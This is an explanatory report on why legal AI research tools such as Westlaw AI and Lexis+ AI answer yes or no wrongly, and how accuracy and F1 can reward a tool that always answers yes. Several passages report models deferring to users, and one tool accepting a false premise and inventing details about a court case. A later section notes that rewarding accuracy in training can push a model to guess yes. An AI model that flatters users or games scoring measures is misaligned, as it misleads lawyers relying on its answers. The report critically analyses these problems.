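Nobody seems to have published results for the best current models on LaborBench's questions. The nearest evidence is in *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026), which reanalyzes 11 models' answers to questions about amounts in French tax law on particular dates. In one version of the test, the models could search only the law's current text, even though the questions often depended on an earlier version. About 73% of their wrong answers repeated an amount from the text they had retrieved, so the models were using law that was on the right subject but did not apply.

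Feng also ran a more controlled test with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The questions were about income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Before each question, Feng inserted a reference entry containing either another state's limit or the same state's 2018 limit. The models repeated the inserted figure in 90% of their answers. There was little to indicate to them that the entry was unreliable, but the same is true of the search results given to a survey tool's language model.

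These questions asked for amounts, so they don't show a preference for yes. When Feng turned the Medicaid questions into yes-or-no form, the open models got 56.4% right, but they were answering from memory. Search can't fully explain the preference for yes, because Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* that one small model preferred yes on almost every housing-law question, even when given the correct statute.

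### How STARA tests each provision

STARA, the Stanford tool that scored highest in the 2026 test, reaches a no differently. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from RegLab, which built it, most AI research systems gather some relevant documents and summarize them. STARA instead checks provisions one at a time and then combines the results. It answers no only if every provision on its shortlist has failed that check.

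STARA first splits a legal code into its smallest numbered parts, then regroups them into chunks of about 1,000 words. It adds up to four kinds of context to each chunk:

- headings that show where the chunk sits in the code
- definitions of terms that the chunk uses, even if they come from a distant section
- the "lead-in", or the opening words of a sentence that continues as a numbered list
- any later text that changes the chunk's meaning.

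Surani and colleagues illustrate this with a paragraph of the US Code about cost savings from moving agencies into "the Corporation". A reader can't tell from the paragraph alone what anyone has to do about the savings. The lead-in shows that it is one item in a plan that the president must send to Congress, and the definition identifies the Corporation. An ordinary search system retrieved the paragraphs on either side, which contained neither piece of information.

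A keyword filter then produces a shortlist, which can contain several thousand provisions. A language model compares each one with written criteria and either rejects it or marks it as relevant with an explanation.

Surani and colleagues measured what the added context contributes by building the system up in stages and asking each version to find federal crimes.

| Version of STARA | Precision | Recall |
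|---|---|---|
| Plain text of the law | 0.58 | 0.990 |
| With detailed criteria and examples | 0.76 | 0.987 |
| With lead-ins and later text as well | 0.96 | 0.984 |
| With headings, definitions and cross-references as well | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Even the simplest version found nearly every crime, but many of the provisions it returned were not crimes. Surani and colleagues suggest that finding provisions that look like crimes is easy, but telling crimes apart from civil penalties and disciplinary rules is much harder. Later versions removed most of the false positives with almost no loss of recall. The improvement came mainly from the criteria and the lead-ins. Each precision figure comes from a sample of 50 provisions, so the final increase from 0.96 to 0.98 is a difference of one provision.

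This is the best evidence that adding context can keep related law from producing a wrong yes, although it comes from one task in one legal code. On unemployment law, STARA still made some of the same mistakes as Westlaw AI. It answered that Michigan could deduct food-stamp debts because a state law lets the unemployment agency share information with the food-stamp program. It also counted a Michigan benefit formula that applies only to claims from before October 2000. Afane and colleagues attribute many of STARA's reasoning errors to questions that didn't specify whether expired rules like this one should count.

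STARA needed days to complete the whole benchmark because it had to test so many provisions. The keyword filters shorten the wait, but they can discard the right provision before the language model reads it. Of STARA's 69 missed yeses, 24 came from two question types on which states word their laws very differently. The delay is a bigger obstacle than the price, at least on smaller jobs. A search of San Francisco's municipal code and resolutions took 20 minutes and cost about 86 cents in computing.

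### What a short query leaves out

A short query can leave out the definitions that determine whether the answer is yes or no. For the farm-worker question, Westlaw AI didn't receive the definitions that count greenhouses as farms and exclude businesses that mainly resell produce. Without them, a tool could mistake different wording about greenhouses for a different rule.

Westlaw AI made a similar mistake when it counted 41 states as departing from the federal definition of an employer. Afane and colleagues found that the count included states that simply repeat the federal thresholds. In the staged test of STARA, detailed criteria and examples raised its precision on the same legal text, which suggests that fuller instructions help.

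But other evidence suggests short queries are only part of the explanation. The systems that Hariri and Ho tested had no 300-character limit, and over 40% of their yes answers were still wrong. Lexis+ AI received the full definitions, and its errors were mostly wrong no answers. When it gave a wrong yes, it sometimes confused the same concepts as Westlaw AI. For example, it treated a Texas rule for people with an injury or illness as an alternative base period.

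In at least two cases, Westlaw AI seems to have had the definition it needed. Its answers for Louisiana and Mississippi correctly describe an alternative base period in almost identical words, but the laws it cited contain only the ordinary base period. The shared wording probably came from the query, which would mean Westlaw AI repeated the query's definition as though it were each state's law.

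Afane and colleagues did not test query length on its own. Comparing Westlaw AI with Lexis+ AI can't isolate the effect of length, because the tools also differ in their search methods and probably in their language models. Running the 300-character queries through Lexis+ AI would be a better test. If it then began giving many wrong yes answers, the character limit would explain much of Westlaw AI's tendency to do the same.

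## Whether the language model itself prefers yes or no

The language model could also cause wrong yeses if it leans towards yes regardless of the law it is given. Outsiders can't test this directly in a closed product like Westlaw AI, but researchers have tested many other models for such a preference, with conflicting results. Several studies found that models answer no too often, the opposite of Westlaw AI's problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models are strongly biased towards yes and others towards no.

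### Five wordings of the same question

The evidence for "no" that comes closest to legal research is Braun's experiment on acquiescence bias, because it used legal texts. Braun took about 7,600 questions in English, German and Polish, most of them about contract clauses, and put each one to five models in five wordings. For a clause that might stop a company from competing with its business partner, the wordings were roughly these:

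- Neutral: what kind of clause is this, "Non-Compete" or "Other"?
- Yes or no: does the clause restrict a party's ability to compete?
- Agreement: do you agree that it does?
- Negated agreement: don't you agree that it does?
- Disagreement: do you disagree that it does?

The last four wordings required a one-word answer, yes or no. Yes means "Non-Compete" in the first three of these, and no means it in the last. Braun notes that a yes to "don't you agree" is ambiguous. A model with the human habit of agreeing should answer yes more often than it picks "Non-Compete" in the neutral wording.

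In English, by contrast, switching from the neutral wording to the plain yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to no by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. "Do you agree" had a similar effect, and "don't you agree" had a smaller one. Four of the five models also answered "no" to the disagreement wording more often than they chose the second option in the neutral wording. Braun concluded that the models favor the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

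German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. The same switch to a yes-or-no question changed the number of answers equivalent to "no" by −24% to +220% in German and by −29% to +536% in Polish. Each of these languages had only one task, about unfair or void contract terms, so the difference from English may come more from the tasks than from the languages.

### Why the English result is weaker than it looks

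An increase in noes is evidence of a bias only if the original share of noes was about right, and in Braun's experiment it wasn't. The counts in Braun's appendix imply that the first option (yes) was correct for about 49% of the English questions. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the same counts.

| Model | Increase in no-equivalent answers | Increase without the liability-cap questions | First option chosen, neutral wording | Yes rate, yes-or-no wording |
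|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +190% | +27% | 86% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +203% | +56% | 80% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +144% | +31% | 88% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +31% | −9% | 52% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | +70% | −11% | 63% | 37% |

All five models chose the first option too often in the neutral wording, three of them by 30 points or more. The shift towards no in the yes-or-no wording partly corrected this. Two models still answered yes too often in that wording, and the other three answered yes too rarely.

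Most of the increase came from a single task, which asked whether a clause caps a party's liability. Its neutral wording offered the answers "Cap" and "Uncapped". GPT-4o chose "Cap" for 1,226 of the 1,246 clauses, although only half of them were caps. "Uncapped" is a strange label for a clause that has nothing to do with liability, so the neutral wording may itself have pushed models towards "Cap". With the yes-or-no wording, GPT-4o identified only 209 of the 623 caps. Without this task, two of the five models gave fewer no-equivalent answers after the switch to yes-or-no wording.

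A smaller task, on clauses that forbid a company to solicit its partner's customers, isolates the effect of the answer words. Both versions used the same question, but the answer choices were "Restricted" and "Unrestricted" in the neutral version and "Yes" and "No" in the other. In the neutral version, all five models answered "Restricted" for all 84 clauses, which was wrong for half of the clauses. With "Yes" and "No", their accuracy rose to between 94% and 98%. In this case, almost all the additional noes were correct.

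The disagreement wording doesn't support a general preference for "no" either. A no in that wording means the first option, but Braun compared the number of noes with the number of *second*-option answers in the neutral wording. All five models gave fewer noes than they gave first-option answers in the neutral wording, by 31% to 85%. They leaned towards yes on the "disagree" questions, answering no to between 8% and 47% of them, although no was the correct answer to about 49%.

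But even that lean may not be real, because the models often seem to have misread the question. On liability caps, Gemma's accuracy was 87% in the yes-or-no wording and 12% in the disagreement wording. A model that guessed would score about 50%, so 12% suggests that Gemma usually recognized the clause but answered as if the word "disagree" weren't there.

Braun's counts show that wording can change many of a model's answers. They also show that the same model can lean toward yes on one task and toward no on another. In the plain yes-or-no wording, Llama 3.1 8B answered yes to 92% of the questions about whether a sentence was a definition, though yes was correct for only 52%. On liability caps, it answered yes to 37%, though yes was correct for 50%. The wording and answer options had the same form in both tasks.

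### A model that answered yes too often

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, found clearly too many yes answers in Chinese criminal law. They selected 16 vague legal concepts, such as "dwelling". Stealing from a dwelling carries a heavier penalty than ordinary theft. A model read the facts of a real case and decided whether the concept applied. One court had held that a factory dormitory was not a dwelling because workers only rested there and it had no facilities for cooking or other home life.

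Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model, answered yes 2,285 times and no 367 times, a yes rate of about 86%. The answer key had 1,714 yeses and 837 noes, or about 67% yes. Luo and colleagues don't explain why the totals differ by about a hundred, but the discrepancy is too small to account for the gap between the two rates. A smaller version of the model leaned slightly further towards yes.

The model may have learned from its training data that the answer is usually yes. When Luo and colleagues collected published judgments that discussed these concepts in detail, the concept applied in more than ten cases for every one in which it didn't, which they suggest is because prosecutors mostly bring cases with strong evidence. They then left out many of the yes cases, which reduced the ratio to about two to one. A model that had learned the original ratio would answer yes too often on the reduced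 set, even if it had no general bias toward yes. Luo and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, how often a model wrongly answers yes could depend on how often the answer is yes in writing about the subject. Legal writing tends to discuss states that have a rule more than states that lack one, so the model in a survey tool could learn a similar pattern.

Adding an explanation of the concept to the prompt reduced the surplus of yeses. The model gave 6.23 yeses for every no without an explanation, and 2.72 with one that an AI system had written from past cases. The answer key had 2.05. Most of the drop didn't require new information, because the ratio fell to 3.00 when the model wrote an explanation from memory and then used it.

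The explanation from memory made the model much less inclined to answer yes (a large shift in criterion, in signal-detection terms) but hardly improved its ability to judge cases (its sensitivity). Accuracy rose only from 71.4% to 72.4%, whereas it reached 75.0% with the case-based explanation.

### "No" as a substitute for "I don't know"

Research on language models' bias towards answering no began with reasoning problems. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) turned ordinary questions into yes-or-no ones by adding a proposed answer, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" The models they tested generally had high precision but low recall, so they often answered no when the proposed answer was correct.

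Yu and colleagues traced part of this to the models' attention heads, the components that determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier word. Some heads gave more weight to the word "No" in the instructions than to the word "Yes". Mostly the same heads did this across questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Adjusting only those heads narrowed the gap between precision and recall. Part of the preference therefore didn't depend on the question's subject, at least in these small models from 2023 and 2024.

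Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, then asked when the lean appears. They first sorted questions by whether a model knew the answer, believed a wrong answer or had no relevant knowledge. They then asked every question in two forms. One required a yes or no, and the other offered two full statements to choose from, such as a claim and its negation. Their score compares the two forms. In the terms used here, it is

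negative bias score = ½ [(specificity − recall) in yes-or-no form − (specificity − recall) with full statements]

A positive score means a model leans further towards "no" when it has to produce the word itself. Subtracting the result for full statements removes any lean caused by the content of the questions.

The score was highest when the models lacked relevant knowledge. It was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and data set, so the models seemed to default to "no" without that knowledge. Results with "unanswerable" as a third option support this reading. On questions that GPT-4o lacked the knowledge to answer, 55% to 62% of its noes changed to "unanswerable", compared with 34% to 44% of its yeses. But with the third option, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, also lost 60% of its correct noes on questions it had the knowledge to answer.

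Song and colleagues found that supplying a passage that contained the answer reduced the lean towards no. This fits the rise in recall that Hariri and Ho saw when they added a search step, since a survey tool also supplies text. But Song and colleagues used passages known to be relevant, and didn't test passages that are on the right subject but don't answer the question. A survey tool often retrieves such passages for a state without the rule.

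Unlike models that default to "no", GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3 leaned towards "yes" in Hariri and Ho's tests without a search step, even on state law that their training can't have covered well.

### The verdict, the word and the position

A model may favor "no" for at least three reasons. It may tend to reject propositions, prefer the word "no", or prefer whichever option comes last. An ordinary yes-or-no question can't distinguish these, because answering "no" always means rejecting the proposition, using the word "no" and choosing the last option.

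In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the effects of question wording, answer order and answer labels by varying each independently. Huang gave ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a set of 20 moral dilemmas and collected 1.35 million answers. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Half listed "yes" first and half listed "no" first. Another set used neutral labels such as A and B instead of "yes" and "no", with A meaning the affirmative answer half the time and the negative answer the other half.

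Huang reported each pull on a scale from −1 to +1, where positive numbers mean a pull towards the word "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict. Two models show how different the results were:

| Model, with reasoning switched off | Overall lean in yes-or-no questions | Pull of the word | Pull of the position | Pull of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
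| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned extremely towards "no", but almost all of that lean came from the word and its place on the page. The model had no especially strong tendency to reject propositions. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost neutral on the yes-or-no questions, but it strongly preferred to affirm once neutral labels separated the verdict from the word. A yes-or-no question can hide this preference because a pull towards affirming and a pull away from the word "yes" can cancel out. Several of the other recent models also preferred to affirm.

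The order of the options also complicates Braun's result. Every yes-or-no prompt in that experiment ended with "Yes" followed by "No". Braun kept the order constant on purpose and put the option equivalent to yes first in the neutral wording too. A consistent preference for the last option would therefore affect both wordings and couldn't explain a difference between them. But Huang found that the same model could favor the first option with one pair of labels and the last option with another. If Braun's models favored the last option more when it was "No" than when it was "Other", the fixed order would not have removed the effect. To test this, Braun would have needed to put "No" first in half the prompts.

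Huang's dilemmas have no correct answers, so the effects are probably larger than they would be in legal research. The form of the question hardly mattered when a model clearly favored one course of action, and it mattered most when the model was close to undecided. By the same logic, a preference for yes should matter little when a statute plainly settles the question and more when the retrieved law is merely similar to what was asked about.

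Reasoning before answering changed the models' biases but did not remove them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall lean moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Song and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step usually strengthened the lean towards no. They tested models from 2024, which had no built-in reasoning mode, so Huang's result is probably the better guide to current products.

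Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model classify each one. Two classifiers from different companies agreed 99.3% of the time, and the decisions matched the models' answers on rating scales. Hariri and Ho's research systems also let the model answer in prose before reducing the answer to true or false. That should have limited the effect of any bias toward a particular word, but those systems still answered yes too often. The excess is therefore more likely to come from how the models judged the law than from a bias toward the word "true".

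### Yes-or-no answers compared with ratings

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, compared yes-or-no answers with ratings. They asked five models to play survey respondents and react to 210 statements, including one that abortion should be legal. When the models rated their support from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the ratings indicated support. When they had to answer yes or no, support fell to 60.7%.

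Having to choose between two options made the models more negative, whatever the options were called, so the word "no" doesn't explain this drop. When the models answered with digits instead, support was still lower than in the ratings, at 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did.

A second task, on the tone of news headlines, did show a preference for "no". The models answered no 77% of the time when asked whether a headline was positive, and 59% of the time when asked whether it was negative. Answering no to both questions could sometimes be reasonable, since a headline can be neither positive nor negative, but the prompts defined yes and no as the two opposite tones. When the labels were neutral letters instead, the models classified 75% of the headlines as negative. If they had applied that judgment consistently, they would have answered no only about 25% of the time when asked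 whether a headline was negative.

The models in both tasks leaned towards no, while Huang's newest models tended to prefer affirming. The models are at least a year apart, and opinions about abortion are very different from the contents of a state's unemployment code. Neither result predicts how a survey tool will behave.

### Agreement with the user

A question can also make a model more likely to say yes by hinting that the user expects it. In Braun's English results, every model said yes more often to "do you agree" than to the plain question, and more often still to "don't you agree". The total increase in the yes rate, calculated from the published counts, was between 5 and 16 percentage points. Braun nevertheless found no general tendency for the models to agree.

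Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found the same in a wider test. Many models became more likely to answer yes when a question included an expression that sought agreement. Replacing a word with its opposite, which should reverse the answer, reduced consistency even more. Some of these tendencies were present before the training that turns models into assistants, and that training did not fully remove them.

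Legal research tools can also accept a user's mistakes. The Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?*, published by Magesh and colleagues in 2025, included questions with a false premise. One was why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States. She had actually joined the majority. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct the mistake and added more false information about the case.

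Accepting a false premise is different from preferring yes, because a tool can also accept a false premise in a "why" question, which can't be answered yes or no. But the two can overlap. If someone asks whether small employers are exempt from a state's payroll surcharge, and the state has no such surcharge, a tool that accepts the premise could search for exemptions, find one that belongs to another tax and answer yes.

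The Stanford survey questions are worded neutrally, so deference to the user is unlikely to explain Westlaw AI's 596 false positives, unless the product's hidden instructions encourage such deference.

Changing the format of a legal question can lead the same model to a very different conclusion, even when nobody hints at a preferred answer. Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider showed this in *Not Ready for the Bench*, a 2025 study of whether models can help judges interpret the ordinary meaning of legal texts. Researchers therefore can't tell from a single wording whether a model leans towards yes or gives unstable answers.

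### Correcting for a preferred word

Before a language model answers, it assigns a probability to every word it might write next. Anyone who can see these probabilities can measure the model's preference for one word and offset it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to correct this preference in 12 open-weight models.

Their method starts with about 100 questions with known answers, half of them yes and half no. On such a set, a model without a preference should give the two words the same average score. The score is the logarithm of the word's probability, so a number closer to zero means a more likely word. Any difference between the averages is an estimate of the bias, and the method subtracts each word's average from its score on every new question:

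corrected score for yes = log P(yes) − average log P(yes)

corrected score for no = log P(no) − average log P(no)

The model's answer is then the word with the higher corrected score. Suppose that a model's average scores are −0.4 for yes and −1.6 for no, a strong preference for yes. On a new question, it gives yes −0.6 and no −1.0, so it would normally answer yes. Subtracting the averages gives corrected scores of −0.2 for yes and +0.6 for no, so the answer becomes no. This happens because yes scored only 0.4 higher than no on this question, compared with 1.2 higher on average.

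The practice questions must be balanced between yes and no answers. If the correct answer to 80 of the 100 were yes, a good model would give yes a higher average because yes was usually right, and the correction would treat that knowledge as a bias.

An older method replaces the question with meaningless text such as "N/A" and records which answer the model favors, so it doesn't require practice questions with known answers. In Bhatt and Ivanova's comparison, this method generally gave smaller gains, and it lowered accuracy on some multiple-choice questions.

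Correction can greatly improve the accuracy of a badly biased model. The basic version of Llama 3.1 8B got 59% of a set of reading-comprehension questions right before the correction and about 88% after it. The version trained to follow instructions started at 87% and gained only two points, and it gained nothing on some other questions. The method changes how much evidence a model needs to answer yes, so it can't help a model that can't distinguish questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no.

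Corrections also rarely transfer well to new conditions. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections from one model, prompt style or set of questions to another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original improvement. About 10% of transfers between models in the same family succeeded, as did about 10% between prompt styles and 22% between sets of questions. A correction for questions about food-stamp debts might therefore fail on questions about voluntary contributions.

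Customers of Westlaw AI or Lexis+ AI can't use this method because the products return finished text without the probabilities behind it. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest a rougher alternative for closed models: setting the model to vary its answers, asking the same question many times and counting the yeses. Survey products don't offer customers that setting either. Repeating an ordinary query would show how stable an answer is but not whether it is correct, since a tool could return the same wrong yes every time.

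Vendors with access to the model's probabilities are in a better position, but they would face a harder problem than the one Bhatt and Ivanova solved. Bhatt and Ivanova tested one-word answers to short questions. A survey tool's model reads different statutes for each state and usually writes an explanation, and both the statutes and the explanation can change which answer it favors.

Whether a tool leans toward yes or no depends on the model, the wording and the text that the search supplies, so published results for other models can't establish which way a particular product leans. The only way to find out is to ask each tool questions with known answers and check its finished responses.

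## How answering yes every time can earn a good score

Even a test with known answers can make a biased tool look good. A tool that always answers yes is right whenever the correct answer is yes, so if yes is the correct answer to most of the questions, it can outscore a tool that reads the law.

### What an always-yes tool scores

Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity weighted by the base rate, *p*:

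accuracy = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × specificity

An always-yes tool has a recall of 100% and a specificity of zero. The second term disappears, which leaves an accuracy of exactly *p*. Its precision is also *p*, because its yes answers cover the whole question set. With those values, the F1 formula becomes

F1 = 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

The table compares this tool with an invented one that gets 80% of the yes questions and 80% of the no questions right.

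| Base rate | Always yes: accuracy | Always yes: recall | Always yes: F1 | 80% tool: accuracy | 80% tool: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 0.33 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 42% | 42% | 100% | 0.59 | 80% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 71% | 71% | 100% | 0.83 | 80% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 0.95 | 80% | 0.88 |

When 90% of the correct answers are yes, the always-yes tool wins on all three measures. F1 especially inflates its score, which exceeds its accuracy at every base rate below 100%. At a base rate of 71%, its F1 score is only 0.02 below that of a tool that can tell the two kinds of question apart. The always-yes tool's balanced accuracy is 50% in every row, compared with 80% for the other tool.

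Subtracting balanced accuracy from accuracy shows how much of a score comes from the mix of questions:

accuracy − balanced accuracy = (*p* − ½) × (recall − specificity)

A tool that leans towards yes has higher recall than specificity, which is equivalent to having a negative criterion in signal-detection theory. Balanced accuracy weights recall and specificity equally, while accuracy weights them by the shares of yes and no among the correct answers. A lean towards yes therefore raises accuracy above balanced accuracy when most correct answers are yes, and lowers it below when most are no. With an even split, the two measures are equal.

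### When most correct answers are yes

Westlaw AI answered yes to all 24 questions about who can be excluded from unemployment insurance. Seventeen of those answers were correct, which gave it an accuracy of 71% and an F1 score of 0.83. Lexis+ AI, in its all-states mode, got 16 right, for an accuracy of 66%. Westlaw AI was therefore slightly more accurate, even though its answers contained no information about which states had the exclusion.

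Balanced accuracy reverses that ranking, with Westlaw AI at 50% and Lexis+ AI between 64% and 76%. The Lexis+ AI range is inferred, because Afane and colleagues don't report its recall and specificity on these questions. At least eight of its all-states answers must have been False, because eight changed from False to True when the query was narrowed to three states. Only four splits between correct yeses and correct noes fit both that fact and its total of 16 correct answers, and they give the range above.

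Two question types in the full test show the same effect on larger sets. The scores below are calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that all fifty states had a scored answer.

| Question | Tool | Accuracy | F1 score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative base period (38 states yes) | Always yes | 76% | 0.86 | 50% |
| Alternative base period | Westlaw AI | 74% | 0.85 | 49% |
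| Alternative base period | Lexis+ AI | 46% | 0.53 | 53% |
| Alternative base period | STARA | 90% | 0.93 | 88% |
| Voluntary payments (28 states yes) | Always yes | 56% | 0.72 | 50% |
| Voluntary payments | Westlaw AI | 60% | 0.71 | 56% |
| Voluntary payments | Lexis+ AI | 60% | 0.44 | 64% |
| Voluntary payments | STARA | 90% | 0.91 | 91% |

On the alternative base period, Westlaw AI answered no only once, and that answer was wrong, so its 74% accuracy came entirely from yes answers. Lexis+ AI's accuracy was 28 points lower, but its balanced accuracy was slightly higher. Neither tool did much better than chance at telling the states with this rule from the states without it.

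The paper's counts for Missouri are inconsistent. In its summary table, one of Westlaw AI's 12 apparent false positives is counted as a valid find that the Labor Department had missed, and according to the main text, all three systems got Missouri right. But the appendix lists all 12 as errors, each for a different state, and Missouri is not among them. Adding Missouri would make 13 states outside the department's list, which with the 38 on it would total 51 states instead of 50. If Missouri was one of the 12, counting it as correct would raise Westlaw AI's accuracy from 74% to 76% and an always-yes tool's from 76% to 78%.

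On voluntary payments, the two commercial products both had 60% accuracy, with 20 errors each, but 16 of Westlaw AI's errors were wrong yeses and all of Lexis+ AI's were wrong noes. Westlaw AI had a much higher F1 score because F1 doesn't count the 22 states for which Lexis+ AI correctly answered no, while Lexis+ AI had higher balanced accuracy. Someone choosing between the products could justify either one, or call them equal, by picking the measure.

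### When most correct answers are no

A bias towards yes lowers a tool's score on some question sets, though it is often said to inflate scores. One question type asked about self-employment assistance, which lets unemployed people keep receiving benefits while they start a business. The Labor Department lists only ten states with such a program or a law authorizing one, so always answering no would score 80%.

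Westlaw AI answered yes for 14 states outside that list, so its accuracy was at most 72% even if it also found all ten listed states. Lexis+ AI found only six of the ten, but it answered yes for no more than four other states, so its accuracy was at least 84%. It therefore led Westlaw AI by at least 12 points on this question, after trailing it by 28 on the alternative base period.

Omissions from the answer key account for a little of that gap. Afane and colleagues confirmed that five states missing from the key also had a program or an authorizing law, and Westlaw AI had found three of them. Adding those five to the key raises Westlaw AI's highest possible score to 74% and lowers the always-no score to 70%, while Lexis+ AI still scores at least 82%.

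Westlaw AI may have done much worse on the question about employer definitions. It counted 41 states as departing from the federal definition, but Afane and colleagues seem to say that all 41 repeat the federal thresholds. If so, Westlaw AI was right about at most nine states, or 18%.

The bias also lowered Westlaw AI's accuracy on the full benchmark. Its published scores imply that yes was the correct answer to about 42% of the questions, although the always-yes row in the paper's table is based on 50%. At 42%, its specificity is roughly 34% and its balanced accuracy about 63%, five points above its actual accuracy of 58%. Lexis+ AI leaned towards no, which raised its accuracy to 64%, above its balanced accuracy of about 59%. Lexis+ AI was therefore more accurate overall but worse than Westlaw AI at separating yes questions from no questions, and neither was good at it.

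The accuracy of both tools would be very different on other mixes of questions. If their recall and specificity stayed the same, Westlaw AI would be about 85% accurate and Lexis+ AI about 35% accurate on a set with a base rate of 90%. With a base rate of 20%, Westlaw AI would get about 45% and Lexis+ AI about 77%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because real question sets also differ in difficulty. Still, readers can learn little from a vendor's accuracy figure unless they also know the share of test questions whose correct answer was yes.

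### Why perfect consistency proves little

Afane and colleagues rate Westlaw AI's answers to the 24 questions as 100% consistent across the two query modes, and Lexis+ AI's as only 50% consistent. Consistency is normally a good sign, since a lawyer can't rely on an answer that changes with an irrelevant setting. But a tool that always answers yes would score 100% whatever the law is.

The same goes, to a lesser degree, for any tool that nearly always answers yes. Suppose a tool ignores the question and answers yes at random with probability *y*. Two runs will agree with probability

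*y*² + (1 − *y*)²

This is 50% for a coin toss, but about 90% for a tool that answers yes 95% of the time. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for such agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is undefined for Westlaw AI's 24 answers because they never varied. Observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

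Lexis+ AI's changes were more informative than Westlaw AI's agreement. Eight of Lexis+ AI's 12 changes corrected a wrong answer. Those eight were its only wrong answers to begin with, so the 12 answers that stayed the same were all correct.

On these 24 questions, a lawyer could have trusted Lexis+ AI whenever its two modes agreed and checked the statute whenever they didn't. Westlaw AI's modes always agreed, even on the seven wrong answers. The sample is too small to establish this as a working rule for Lexis+ AI, but it does show that a less consistent tool can be better at alerting lawyers to possible errors.

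### How legal benchmarks handle the problem

Researchers who build legal tests have known for years that answering yes every time can earn a good score. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal reasoning tasks, 112 of which have two possible answers. One asks whether a post on a legal advice forum raises an issue about public benefits, and another asks whether a contract clause gives one party the right to audit the other's books. *LegalBench* scores classification tasks by balanced accuracy because some tasks have far more of one answer than the other.

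That choice mattered for at least one of the 20 models tested. Incite-Base, a small open model, gave the same answer to every question in nine of the tasks that asked it to spot legal issues. Its average score on issue-spotting was 50.1%. With plain accuracy, its score on each of the nine would have been the share of questions for which that answer was correct, which could be anywhere from very low to very high.

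Balanced accuracy still has to be compared with 50%, not zero, because a model can get 50% by answering yes every time. Claude-1, then one of the leading commercial models, averaged 58.1% on the same category, only eight points better than Incite-Base.

Later work on the same tasks doesn't always keep the original measure. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained small models on legal reasoning and tested them on two of LegalBench's classification tasks. In one, the model decides whether a passage from a court's opinion relies on statistical evidence, and in the other it answers yes-or-no questions about New York's ethics rules for judges. They scored both by plain accuracy, though they used macro-F1, which gives each possible answer equal weight, for a yes-or-no task from a Chinese benchmark.

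Their best model scored 96.4% on the statistical-evidence task, ahead of 94.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. All the published scores on this task are consistent with a test of 55 questions, which would make the lead a single question. A model with so few errors is unlikely to have a substantial bias toward one answer unless the other answer is very rare in the test. The bias could be larger on the ethics task, where their model scored 68.8% and GPT-5.1 scored 83.6%, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors were mostly wrong yeses or wrong noes.

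The choice of measure can also affect the model itself. Hu and colleagues train their models with rewards based on the same kinds of measure they use in the final evaluation, including accuracy. If yes is the correct answer to most of the training questions, rewarding accuracy encourages the model to lean towards yes when it is unsure. Their scores don't show whether this happened, but balanced training questions or a balanced reward would remove the incentive.

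The best-known public ranking on these tasks also appears to use plain accuracy. Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, updated on October 1, 2026, labels its scores "accuracy" and puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%. An earlier version from April 2025, Vals AI's *LegalBench Benchmark*, uses the same term throughout and doesn't mention balanced accuracy. The label isn't conclusive, because a site could shorten "balanced accuracy" to "accuracy." The top three models are within 0.3 points of one another, so a small difference between the two measures could change their order.

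### A model that mostly picked the commonest outcome

*UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) gave 11 models the facts of 800 Ukrainian court cases and asked them to predict the outcome from six options, including "granted", "denied" and "guilty". The correct answer was "granted" in 61% of the cases, so a model could score 61% by always answering "granted", without reading any of the cases.

NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3 had the highest accuracy, 62.3%. It identified 97% of the "granted" cases but none of the "guilty" ones. This means that about 59 of its 62 points came from "granted" cases, and that it got only about 8% of the others right. It beat always answering "granted" by about one point, well within the test's margin of error of 3.4 points. Amazon's Nova Pro identified fewer of the "granted" cases (62%), but it identified 86% of the "guilty" and 43% of the "denied" ones.

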